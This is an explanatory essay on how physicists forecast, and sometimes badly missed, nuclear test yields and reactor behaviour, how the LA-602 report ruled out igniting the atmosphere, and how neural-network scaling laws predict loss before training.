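Los Alamos was less sure of the implosion bomb. The test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, wrote that a test was essential because of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device. His other reason, according to Carr, was that the enemy might recover the plutonium if the bomb failed over Japan.

Forecasts for the Trinity test were low. The Target Committee had planned for Fat Man yields of 0.7, 2 or 5 kilotons. On 10 July, six days before the test, the laboratory put the most probable yield at 4 kilotons, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, which reproduces a history of the wartime laboratory. Hutterer (2022), in *Revising Trinity*, reports guesses from under 1 kiloton to Edward Teller's 45. Isidor Rabi won the betting pool with 18, but only because the low numbers were taken by the time he entered.

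Not all of these numbers came from calculation. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, guessed about 1 kiloton because he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations, as he says in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Others doubted his explosives. On 14 July the laboratory set off a copy of the device without plutonium, and the data seemed to show that the implosion would be too weak. According to Grant (2020), in *The Trinity test*, Bethe went through the data again and concluded that the implosion would be strong enough. A low forecast could reflect a low calculated yield or a fear that the bomb would not work properly, and we can rarely tell which from the surviving numbers.

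*Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes the computing behind the test as among the most extensive assembled by then. Los Alamos used people with desk calculators as well as punched-card machines, so the problem was not a lack of effort.

Trinity's official yield was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and 21 from 1963. Chemists estimated the yield by collecting debris and comparing the number of fissions with the amount of plutonium left over, which gives the share of plutonium that fissioned. Fission products and plutonium condense differently as a fireball cools, so a given piece of debris may not contain them in the right proportion. Results differed by about 20% between samples. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, re-estimated the yield from thirteen pieces of the green glass that the explosion made out of the desert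 floor. The short-lived zirconium that the original chemists had measured had since decayed into stable molybdenum, which slightly changed the natural mixture of molybdenum isotopes in the glass. Selby's team measured that change with modern instruments and calculated a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons.

| | Plutonium implosion bomb (kilotons) | Uranium gun bomb (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Target Committee's planning values, May 1945 | 0.7, 2 or 5 | 5 or 15 |
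| Most probable yield, 10 July 1945 | 4 | none found |
| Groves, 24 July 1945, after Trinity | 15 | more than 10, perhaps 30 |
| Later estimates of the actual yield | 21, or 24.8 ± 2 (Trinity); 21 (Nagasaki) | 15, or 16 ± 2 (Hiroshima) |

The scientists had thought of Little Boy as their more powerful bomb, but after one test they knew that the plutonium bomb was probably more powerful.

The low forecast also affected safety. According to Atomic Archive, the safety provisions allowed for a yield of at most 20 kilotons, slightly below the official figure and well below the new one. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that nobody outside the area the project controlled would be measurably exposed to radiation. Grant writes that the explosion produced a lot of fallout because the tower holding the device was too short for a blast of that size.

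After one test, it was still uncertain how well the next bomb would perform. In a letter of 23 July, Oppenheimer estimated a 12% chance that the first Fat Man used in combat would perform below its best, including a 6% chance of less than 5 kilotons and a 2% chance of less than 1. These odds covered the part of the risk that he could calculate. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the letter on the Nuclear Secrecy blog (2020), points out that they leave out component failure, which may have been the larger danger in a device with so many custom-made parts.

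Calculations of the yield could go wrong even after the explosion. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10 kilotons from how far they moved. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, shows that Fermi probably relied on a simple theory of blast waves. An early machine calculation of how much energy stays in the blast would have led him to about 90 kilotons, which Katz calls impossible. Katz suspects that the numerical method itself introduced an error, of a kind few people understood at the time.

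### Plutonium-240

Los Alamos built the implosion bomb because an earlier prediction had failed. It had first planned a plutonium gun, Thin Man, that would work like Little Boy. By the end of 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, theory and experiment both indicated that a uranium or plutonium bomb would explode if the engineers could build it.

The measurements behind that view came from tiny samples that physicists had made with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. But the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. If the plutonium-239 stays there, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. This isotope often splits without being struck by anything (spontaneous fission), releasing neutrons each time. In a gun, those neutrons would start the chain reaction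 while the two pieces were still coming together, and the plutonium would blow itself apart with very little yield.

Chadwick recounts that in spring 1944 Segrè measured the first samples of reactor-made plutonium and found a spontaneous fission rate five times higher than the laboratory had expected. This plutonium came from an experimental reactor at Clinton, Tennessee. Richard Rhodes, in an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*, says it came from the big reactors at Hanford, Washington, but the first of those didn't start until September, two months after Los Alamos had given up the plutonium gun.

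The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium-240 would form. Bernstein (2007), a physicist writing to correct an obituary, says that high rates of spontaneous fission were no surprise, but the amount of plutonium-240 in the reactor product was. The predictions were for a purer material than the factories would deliver, so more careful measurements on the cyclotron samples would have made them more precise without making them apply to the reactor product.

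Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. The setback was limited because Segrè had tested the real material before anyone built a bomb with it, and a small group was already working on implosion. Implosion makes the plutonium supercritical much faster than a gun can, so stray neutrons have less time to start the reaction early. Within a month Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The uranium gun could go ahead because uranium has a much lower rate of spontaneous fission. Carr begins the story of Trinity here, because the design that replaced the plutonium gun was too complicated to trust without a full test.

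### Xenon-135

Two months later, Hanford's B reactor, the first built to make plutonium in quantity, shut down on its own. Operators had brought it to about 9 megawatts soon after midnight on 27 September 1944. Within hours the power began to fall, although they kept withdrawing control rods, and by evening the reaction had stopped. The next morning the reactor restarted, but its power fell again.

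John Wheeler, who was advising the builders, recognised that a neutron absorber was building up while the reactor ran and decaying while it was off. From the timing, he identified it as xenon-135, which forms when iodine-135, a common fission product, decays. Its absorption cross-section for slow neutrons is about 2.6 million barns, roughly a thousand times that of the cadmium Fermi had used to hold the Chicago pile below critical.

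A short calculation shows why earlier reactors hadn't revealed it. About 6.4% of fissions eventually produce a nucleus of xenon-135. The xenon disappears in two ways, by radioactive decay at a rate λ and by absorbing neutrons at a rate σφ, where σ is the cross-section and φ the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. Once production and loss balance, the number of neutrons that xenon absorbs for every fission is

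0.064 × σφ/(λ + σφ)

When the flux is low, σφ is much smaller than λ, so nearly all the xenon decays before it can absorb a neutron, and the loss is negligible. The Chicago pile ran at no more than about 200 watts, less than a millionth of B's design power of 250 megawatts. As the flux rises, the loss approaches 0.064 neutrons per fission. That is nearly 3% of the 2.4 neutrons a fission releases, whereas k for the Chicago pile exceeded 1 by only 0.06%. The loss in B's first run was far below this limit, but its operators had loaded only part of the fuel, so k was only slightly above 1 there too.

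This happened because the calculations left out how the reactor's own operation changed its composition, not because of an error in the calculations for the clean reactor. Wheeler had worried in general terms that some fission product might absorb neutrons strongly, but nobody had measured the cross-section of xenon-135.

Spare fuel channels saved the design. Physicists in Chicago had specified 1,500 channels in a roughly cylindrical arrangement. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, added more in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004, though some of the physicists thought this wasteful. With uranium in the extra channels, the reactor could produce enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and it reached full power in February 1945. DuPont did not need to know about xenon for the margin to work, because adding fuel would raise k whatever was absorbing the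 neutrons. But the size of the margin was a guess, and a stronger absorber could have used it up.

### Lithium-7

The Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, was the worst of the three misses for people nearby. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it could be anywhere from 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

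A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Bravo's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium fuses readily with the deuterium. Most of the lithium in the device was the other natural isotope, lithium-7. By the usual account, the designers treated lithium-7 as practically inert because they expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes nearly a second to decay, far too long to matter in an explosion.

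But a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts can also break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons of 14 million electronvolts, so plenty of neutrons had enough energy. The reaction supplied extra tritium, as well as extra neutrons that caused more fission in the uranium elsewhere in the device. The designers had left this reaction out, so their range of 4 to 8 megatons did not include its effect.

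The physicists learned of it from the explosion. Fallout spread east over inhabited islands, partly because the explosion was much larger than expected and partly because of unfavourable winds, which forecasters had noticed before the test. The fallout exposed more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, and the evacuations took two to three days. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, outside the danger zone the United States had declared. All 23 crew members suffered radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

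Distance limited the damage, since the device was on a remote atoll, the firing crew was in a concrete bunker about 30 kilometres away, and most other personnel were on ships. But the United States had drawn the danger zone for a smaller explosion and better winds, so the zone did not protect people just outside it. For the remaining tests in the series, the United States enlarged the zone to a circle about 1,400 kilometres across.

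The later tests show that the designers had more to understand than lithium-7. Castle Romeo, which also contained a lot of lithium-7, yielded 11 megatons, compared with an original forecast of 4. Castle Koon, in April, yielded only 110 kilotons, when its designers expected about 1 megaton.

### What the tests taught the codes

After the war, American weapon designers moved from short formulas to large computer programs, which they call codes. A code simulates how neutrons, heat and material move during an explosion, in small time steps. It starts from physical laws and measured constants, but designers could not measure everything that happens inside an exploding weapon, and early computers could not simulate all of it in enough detail. Designers therefore added adjustable factors to their codes and set them so that the results matched past tests. The United States carried out 1,054 tests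 between 1945 and 1992, which gave designers many results to match.

This makes a weapon code part first-principles calculation and part fitted curve. The tests give good reason to trust it for designs close to those that have been exploded. For designs further from these, a factor that made up for missing physics may no longer have the right value. For decades, for example, designers could reproduce certain test results only with an adjustment that seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, explained the discrepancy only in the 2000s, and the explanation is classified.

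The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in September 1992, and its laboratories now study different parts of the physics separately. In Nevada they use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Elsewhere they take X-ray pictures of mock implosions, heat small targets with powerful lasers, and run far more detailed simulations than designers could during the years of testing. Each year the laboratory directors report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

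One tool for this judgement compares a margin M with an uncertainty U. M is the difference between the expected performance of some part of the weapon and the minimum needed for the weapon to work. If M/U is well above 1, analysts can be confident in that part. But U includes only recognised uncertainties, so an analyst using this method in February 1954 would have left out tritium from lithium-7.

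Hugh Selby, leader of the radiochemical assessment team at Los Alamos, told Hutterer that since testing ended his colleagues have relied on data collected earlier, and that physicists still use those numbers in modern calculations. The laboratories can improve old measurements, as they did for Trinity, whose new yield is 18% above the previous official figure. But they can't get new measurements for a weapon that differs much from those tested. They have mostly kept changes to existing weapons small enough for the old tests to remain a guide.

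## How did physicists rule out igniting the atmosphere?

Most forecasts of Trinity's yield were wrong by a factor of four or so. An error that large is tolerable when predicting the size of an explosion, but not when predicting whether it will spread through the air and kill everyone. Physicists working on the bomb faced the second question from 1942, and to settle it they needed a limit, not just a best estimate. In the calculation they eventually wrote down, they chose nearly every doubtful assumption to make catastrophe more likely and showed that the reaction would still die out.

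### From Berkeley to Trinity

Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only in extremely hot gas. But an atomic bomb would supply heat, and if the fusing nitrogen heated the air next to it enough, the reaction might keep going.

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe described what followed in an interview published in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said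 in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

Compton was harder to reassure. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that he and Oppenheimer discussed the risk at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the bomb would not ignite the air. No one did those experiments before Trinity, so the physicists tested the bomb without a measured cross-section for nitrogen fusion.

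At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in much more detail. The two apparently wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have been found. The detailed argument survives in a secret report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Popular accounts tend to confuse the two reports. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, dates the report to about six months before the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar to that in LA-602, but we can't tell how much of it was complete by July 1945.

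Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists' conclusions at the time of the test relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing in the same letter that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so it suited him to make the earlier calculation look weaker.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, had a similar worry. He recalled that shortly before the test a man asked him to check some arithmetic, which turned out to be the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for the cross-sections of oxygen and nitrogen, since "there could be no experiments at the needed energy levels". The man answered that he had wanted a check of the arithmetic, not the physics. A friend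 Hamming confided in told him that no one would ever blame him.

Few others seem to have been worried by then. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry was whether the initiator, the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, would work. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, had expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

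### The energy balance in LA-602

A hot region of air can spread a fusion reaction only if fusion heats it faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates. Where they didn't know a quantity, their policy was "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

The physicists concentrated on two nitrogen nuclei fusing, because oxygen, carbon and the noble gases are all more stable than nitrogen. They assumed that every fusion produced magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although some of the other possible results release less energy.

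They also needed the cross-section, which nobody had measured. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, which gives about 2 barns. In one version they used this value at every energy, as if the nuclei didn't repel each other. In another they reduced it at low energies, where nuclei can fuse only by tunnelling, a quantum effect that occasionally lets a particle through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross.

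Fusion then heats the air, per nitrogen nucleus, at the rate

G = ½N⟨σv⟩Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross-section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei and Q is the 17.7 MeV. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in a hot gas, and the ½ avoids counting each pair twice. With σ fixed at 2 barns, this comes to

G ≈ 4.2 × 10⁵ √T MeV per second

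with the temperature T also in MeV. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

The air loses energy mainly through X-rays. At these temperatures the electrons have separated from their nuclei, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays known as bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry their energy away. The electrons get their energy from the nuclei, so the three physicists looked for the electron temperature at which electrons gain energy as fast as they radiate it. At that temperature, the electrons are much cooler than the nuclei. Cooler electrons radiate more slowly, so ignoring the temperature difference would have made the air look safer than it was.

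Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the three called the safety factor, is very large at low temperatures, where few nuclei can fuse, and shrinks as the gas gets hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the passage where they call this decline "disquieting". The ratio falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At 10 MeV the formula gives heating of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus, so the losses are roughly 2.1 million.

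### Heating enough air

A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, but Wiescher and Langanke explain that a bomb heats the air to only a few million. The hot region would also have to be large, because alpha particles would escape from a small one before passing on their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that the region would need a radius of at least 57 metres.

Heating a sphere of air that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material, releasing nearly 30,000 megatons, even if all the energy went into that air. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than 1 kilogram. The physicists also thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, which would make Trinity too small by a factor of about a hundred million. Their abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet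 on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the volume of the necessary bomb as more than 1,000 cubic metres.

The physicists considered what would happen if someone built such a bomb anyway. In a larger sphere of hot air, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and, on average, gain energy from them. This effect, a form of Compton scattering, would cool the air even faster.

The three argued that even if the air were so hot and thick that the X-rays couldn't escape, fusion could not supply nearly enough energy to fill the space with radiation at the temperature required. A rough calculation supports them. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused, it would release about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. Radiation with that much energy in the same volume would have a temperature of about 17 million degrees, nearly 7,000 times below 10 MeV and far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at any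 significant rate. This calculation doesn't depend on the unmeasured cross-section.

The report still ends cautiously. The three thought it "unreasonable to expect" that nitrogen fusion could spread, but allowed a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They considered further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

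Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. Alexander Zucker, one of the young experimenters, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that the cross-section was smaller than the assumed one, and later measurements suggest that it never exceeds about 1 barn. That alone would double the safety factor at 10 MeV.

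Weaver and Wood (1979) redid the analysis in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium could sustain one, but only if a 20-million-megaton bomb set it off. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

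### Why this is a bound and not a prediction

The safety factor of 1.6 is a lower bound for air at 10 MeV. The true ratio is larger because nitrogen nuclei don't fuse every time they touch and don't always release 17.7 MeV when they do. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst about the cross-section, as Lohn's observer does about the unseen faces of her die. A best estimate of the cross-section might have been too low, which would have put the conclusion in doubt, whereas an upper limit fails only if the reason for it is wrong.

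It helped that physicists could easily tell which direction of error was dangerous. Heating rises in proportion to the cross-section, so the largest value is always the worst case. For a critical mass, the dangerous direction depends on the use, since a bomb designer worries that the true value is higher than calculated, while someone storing uranium worries that it is lower.

A nucleus's physical size is a good upper limit on its cross-section here, though not in every case. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons as if it were more than a million times larger than it is. Quantum effects of this kind require the incoming particle to have a wavelength much larger than the nucleus, as slow neutrons do. Nitrogen nuclei moving fast enough to fuse have wavelengths too short for this. Wiescher calls the 2-barn figure crude but most likely a reliable upper limit.

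Two nitrogen nuclei can also release more than 17.7 MeV. If they merge completely into silicon-28, they release about 27 MeV. The three physicists left this reaction out because it is rare and because its energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not help keep the air hot. If they had assumed that every fusion released 27 MeV, the lowest safety factor would have been about 1.04. They were right to leave the reaction out, but most of that margin depended on this judgement.

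A worst-case calculation can cover only the reactions that physicists think of, and the designers of Castle Bravo missed one. Besides nitrogen fusing with nitrogen, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did consider reactions involving hydrogen, because a bomb might raise clouds of steam from the ocean, and further reactions by the particles that fusion produces. They found that these additional reactions would not add enough heat to matter.

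In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman objected to the reasoning behind such assurances. The United States was about to explode a bomb under water, and he worried that it might start a reaction in the sea. Bridgman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best human mind has "not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in entirely new territory. He had no mechanism to suggest, so physicists could not answer his objection by calculation, and it was also hard to act on.

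The analysis overlooked one much less serious effect on the air. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. This can't cause a runaway reaction, because each conversion uses up a neutron and releases none. But by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

### "Three in a million"

The probability quoted in many accounts of this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus, Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. Horgan instead reports that Compton calculated the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is a limit on acceptable risk while the second is an estimate of the danger.

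Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Soon after the war he had been a little more guarded, telling a Senate committee, according to Time, that it "seems extremely unlikely". LA-602 contains no probability, only rates of heating and cooling, and no surviving calculation is known to have produced Compton's figure. The figure is best treated as a disputed recollection, although it is still invoked, including in the name of the physicist Max Tegmark's "Compton constant" for AI.

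In July 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated the story in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about AI development. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead with a test anyway. He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take excessive risks in the same way.

A reply posted online pointed out that the worry was about nitrogen, not oxygen, and nuclear fusion, not burning, and that the physicists had investigated and rejected the danger before the test. The reply is right that they didn't go ahead with the question unresolved, but it overstates the case by putting the probability of ignition at zero, and it takes much of its physics from a report written after the test. In July 1945 the physicists had strong theoretical reasons for confidence but no measurement of the most important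 cross-section.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a proof that something is impossible shows only that it is impossible if the proof is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound and P(X|¬A) the probability if it is not. A safety report provides only P(X|A).

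Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in a hundred. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation of the one in a billion would make no practical difference. If the calculated risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change the total.

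A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They distinguish three kinds of flaw: the theory may be inadequate, the model may omit something, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The man who approached Hamming wanted him to check only the calculation, but Hamming's own doubt was about its inputs.

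Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions for billions of years, and observers can only exist on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

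*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper on how courts should treat such dangers, gives a more extreme example. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster, which is more certainty than anyone can have in an argument.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is already close to zero, an error could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be only slightly lower. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If their method raised a calculated risk of one in a billion to one in a million, a 90% chance that the method was wrong would still leave the risk at about one in ten million.

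The weak point of the formula is P(X|¬A), because no one has data on how often the world ends when a safety argument fails. I used one in a hundred above, but the figure could as easily be one in a million, which would reduce the total in proportion.

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the philosophy blog Reflective Altruism, criticises arguments that assign a small but significant probability to an implausible claim without new evidence. The same criticism applies to anyone who picks a large value for this term and then reports an alarming total. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they think setting it very low also needs an argument.

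A second argument can lower the total risk if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider analysis argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would also keep their electric charge. It further argued that stable, neutral black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

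LA-602 gives two partly independent arguments against ignition. If nitrogen's cross-section had been three times the assumed limit, energy losses would no longer have exceeded gains at 10 MeV, but the Trinity bomb would still have been far too small to heat a large enough sphere of air. The uncertainty about the cross-section that worried Hamming was therefore less dangerous than he thought. A reaction missing from the list could have undermined both arguments, and neither checking the arithmetic nor assuming a larger cross-section for nitrogen would have revealed it.

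## What can be predicted about a neural network before it is trained?

The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere knew the law behind the reaction, so they could calculate a limit even though they had not measured the most important cross-section. Developers of a large neural network also have a formula they can use before training. It predicts the network's loss quite accurately, but nobody has a reliable way to work out from the loss what the network will be able to do.

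### A formula for the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p. The loss is the average of this error over a lot of text. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

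Developers can usually afford to train a very large network only once, so they want to know in advance how to divide their computing power between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks to find out. The networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), and the researchers trained them on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then described the final losses with one formula:

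L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's five constants to the losses they had measured. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data term by about 18%. Each further doubling cuts the term by the same percentage, so the absolute reductions get smaller, and the loss never falls below E.

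For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is

A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a network that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Gopher, an older network, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on more than four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

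Gopher's developers had followed the practice of their time. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law implying that someone with ten times the computing power should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which developers usually reduce as a run proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length, so the losses they recorded for shorter training were too high. Many measurements shared this bias, as with the early fission cross-sections. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have given the lowest loss for the same computing power.

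### Checking the constants

Hoffmann's constants were also slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published graph, and found that the published formula fitted them badly.

One cause was rounding. The unrounded value of β was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The other was an error in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. The team has confirmed this. The same mistake made their results look far too certain. They gave one exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish, while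 the team had probably done fewer than 500.

Here is the loss for Chinchilla with each set of constants.

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The totals are close even though the refitted data term is less than half the published one, because a higher E makes up the difference. Oppenheimer's errors of 1943 cancelled by luck, but here the cancellation is a normal result of fitting, because when a program adjusts five constants to match a set of totals, an error in one can offset an error in another. The formula then works well for networks similar to those in the data, and less well for other questions. For a network like Chinchilla, the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter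 with the original constants and about 20 with the refitted ones, and Hoffmann's team used 20. If size and data were unlimited, the loss could fall by a further 0.25 according to the original constants, or 0.16 according to the refitted ones.

Problems like this are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce the work.

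### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known success came from OpenAI in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a simpler formula,

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and c is the part of the loss that more computing power can't remove. OpenAI fitted it to small networks, some of which had used 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4 would. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and tested it on the company's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate. It also predicted some of GPT-4's scores on programming problems from smaller networks.

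This extrapolation covered a far wider range than Fermi's for the Chicago pile, but OpenAI had no comparable theory of why the loss should keep following a power law.

The difference from the critical mass formula is even larger, because that formula's constants came from separate measurements of the parts. Hoffmann's team had reasons for splitting the loss into three terms, but they got every constant from whole training runs, so those runs are more like integral experiments. A developer who changes the training text or the network's design generally needs new runs to find the new constants.

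The two formulas also differ in what they predict. The first gives a critical mass, which is itself a threshold. The second gives a network's loss, and no theory gives the loss at which a network becomes able to write a working computer virus.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

People care about downstream capability, meaning what a network can do on real tasks, but this doesn't always improve as smoothly as the loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities.

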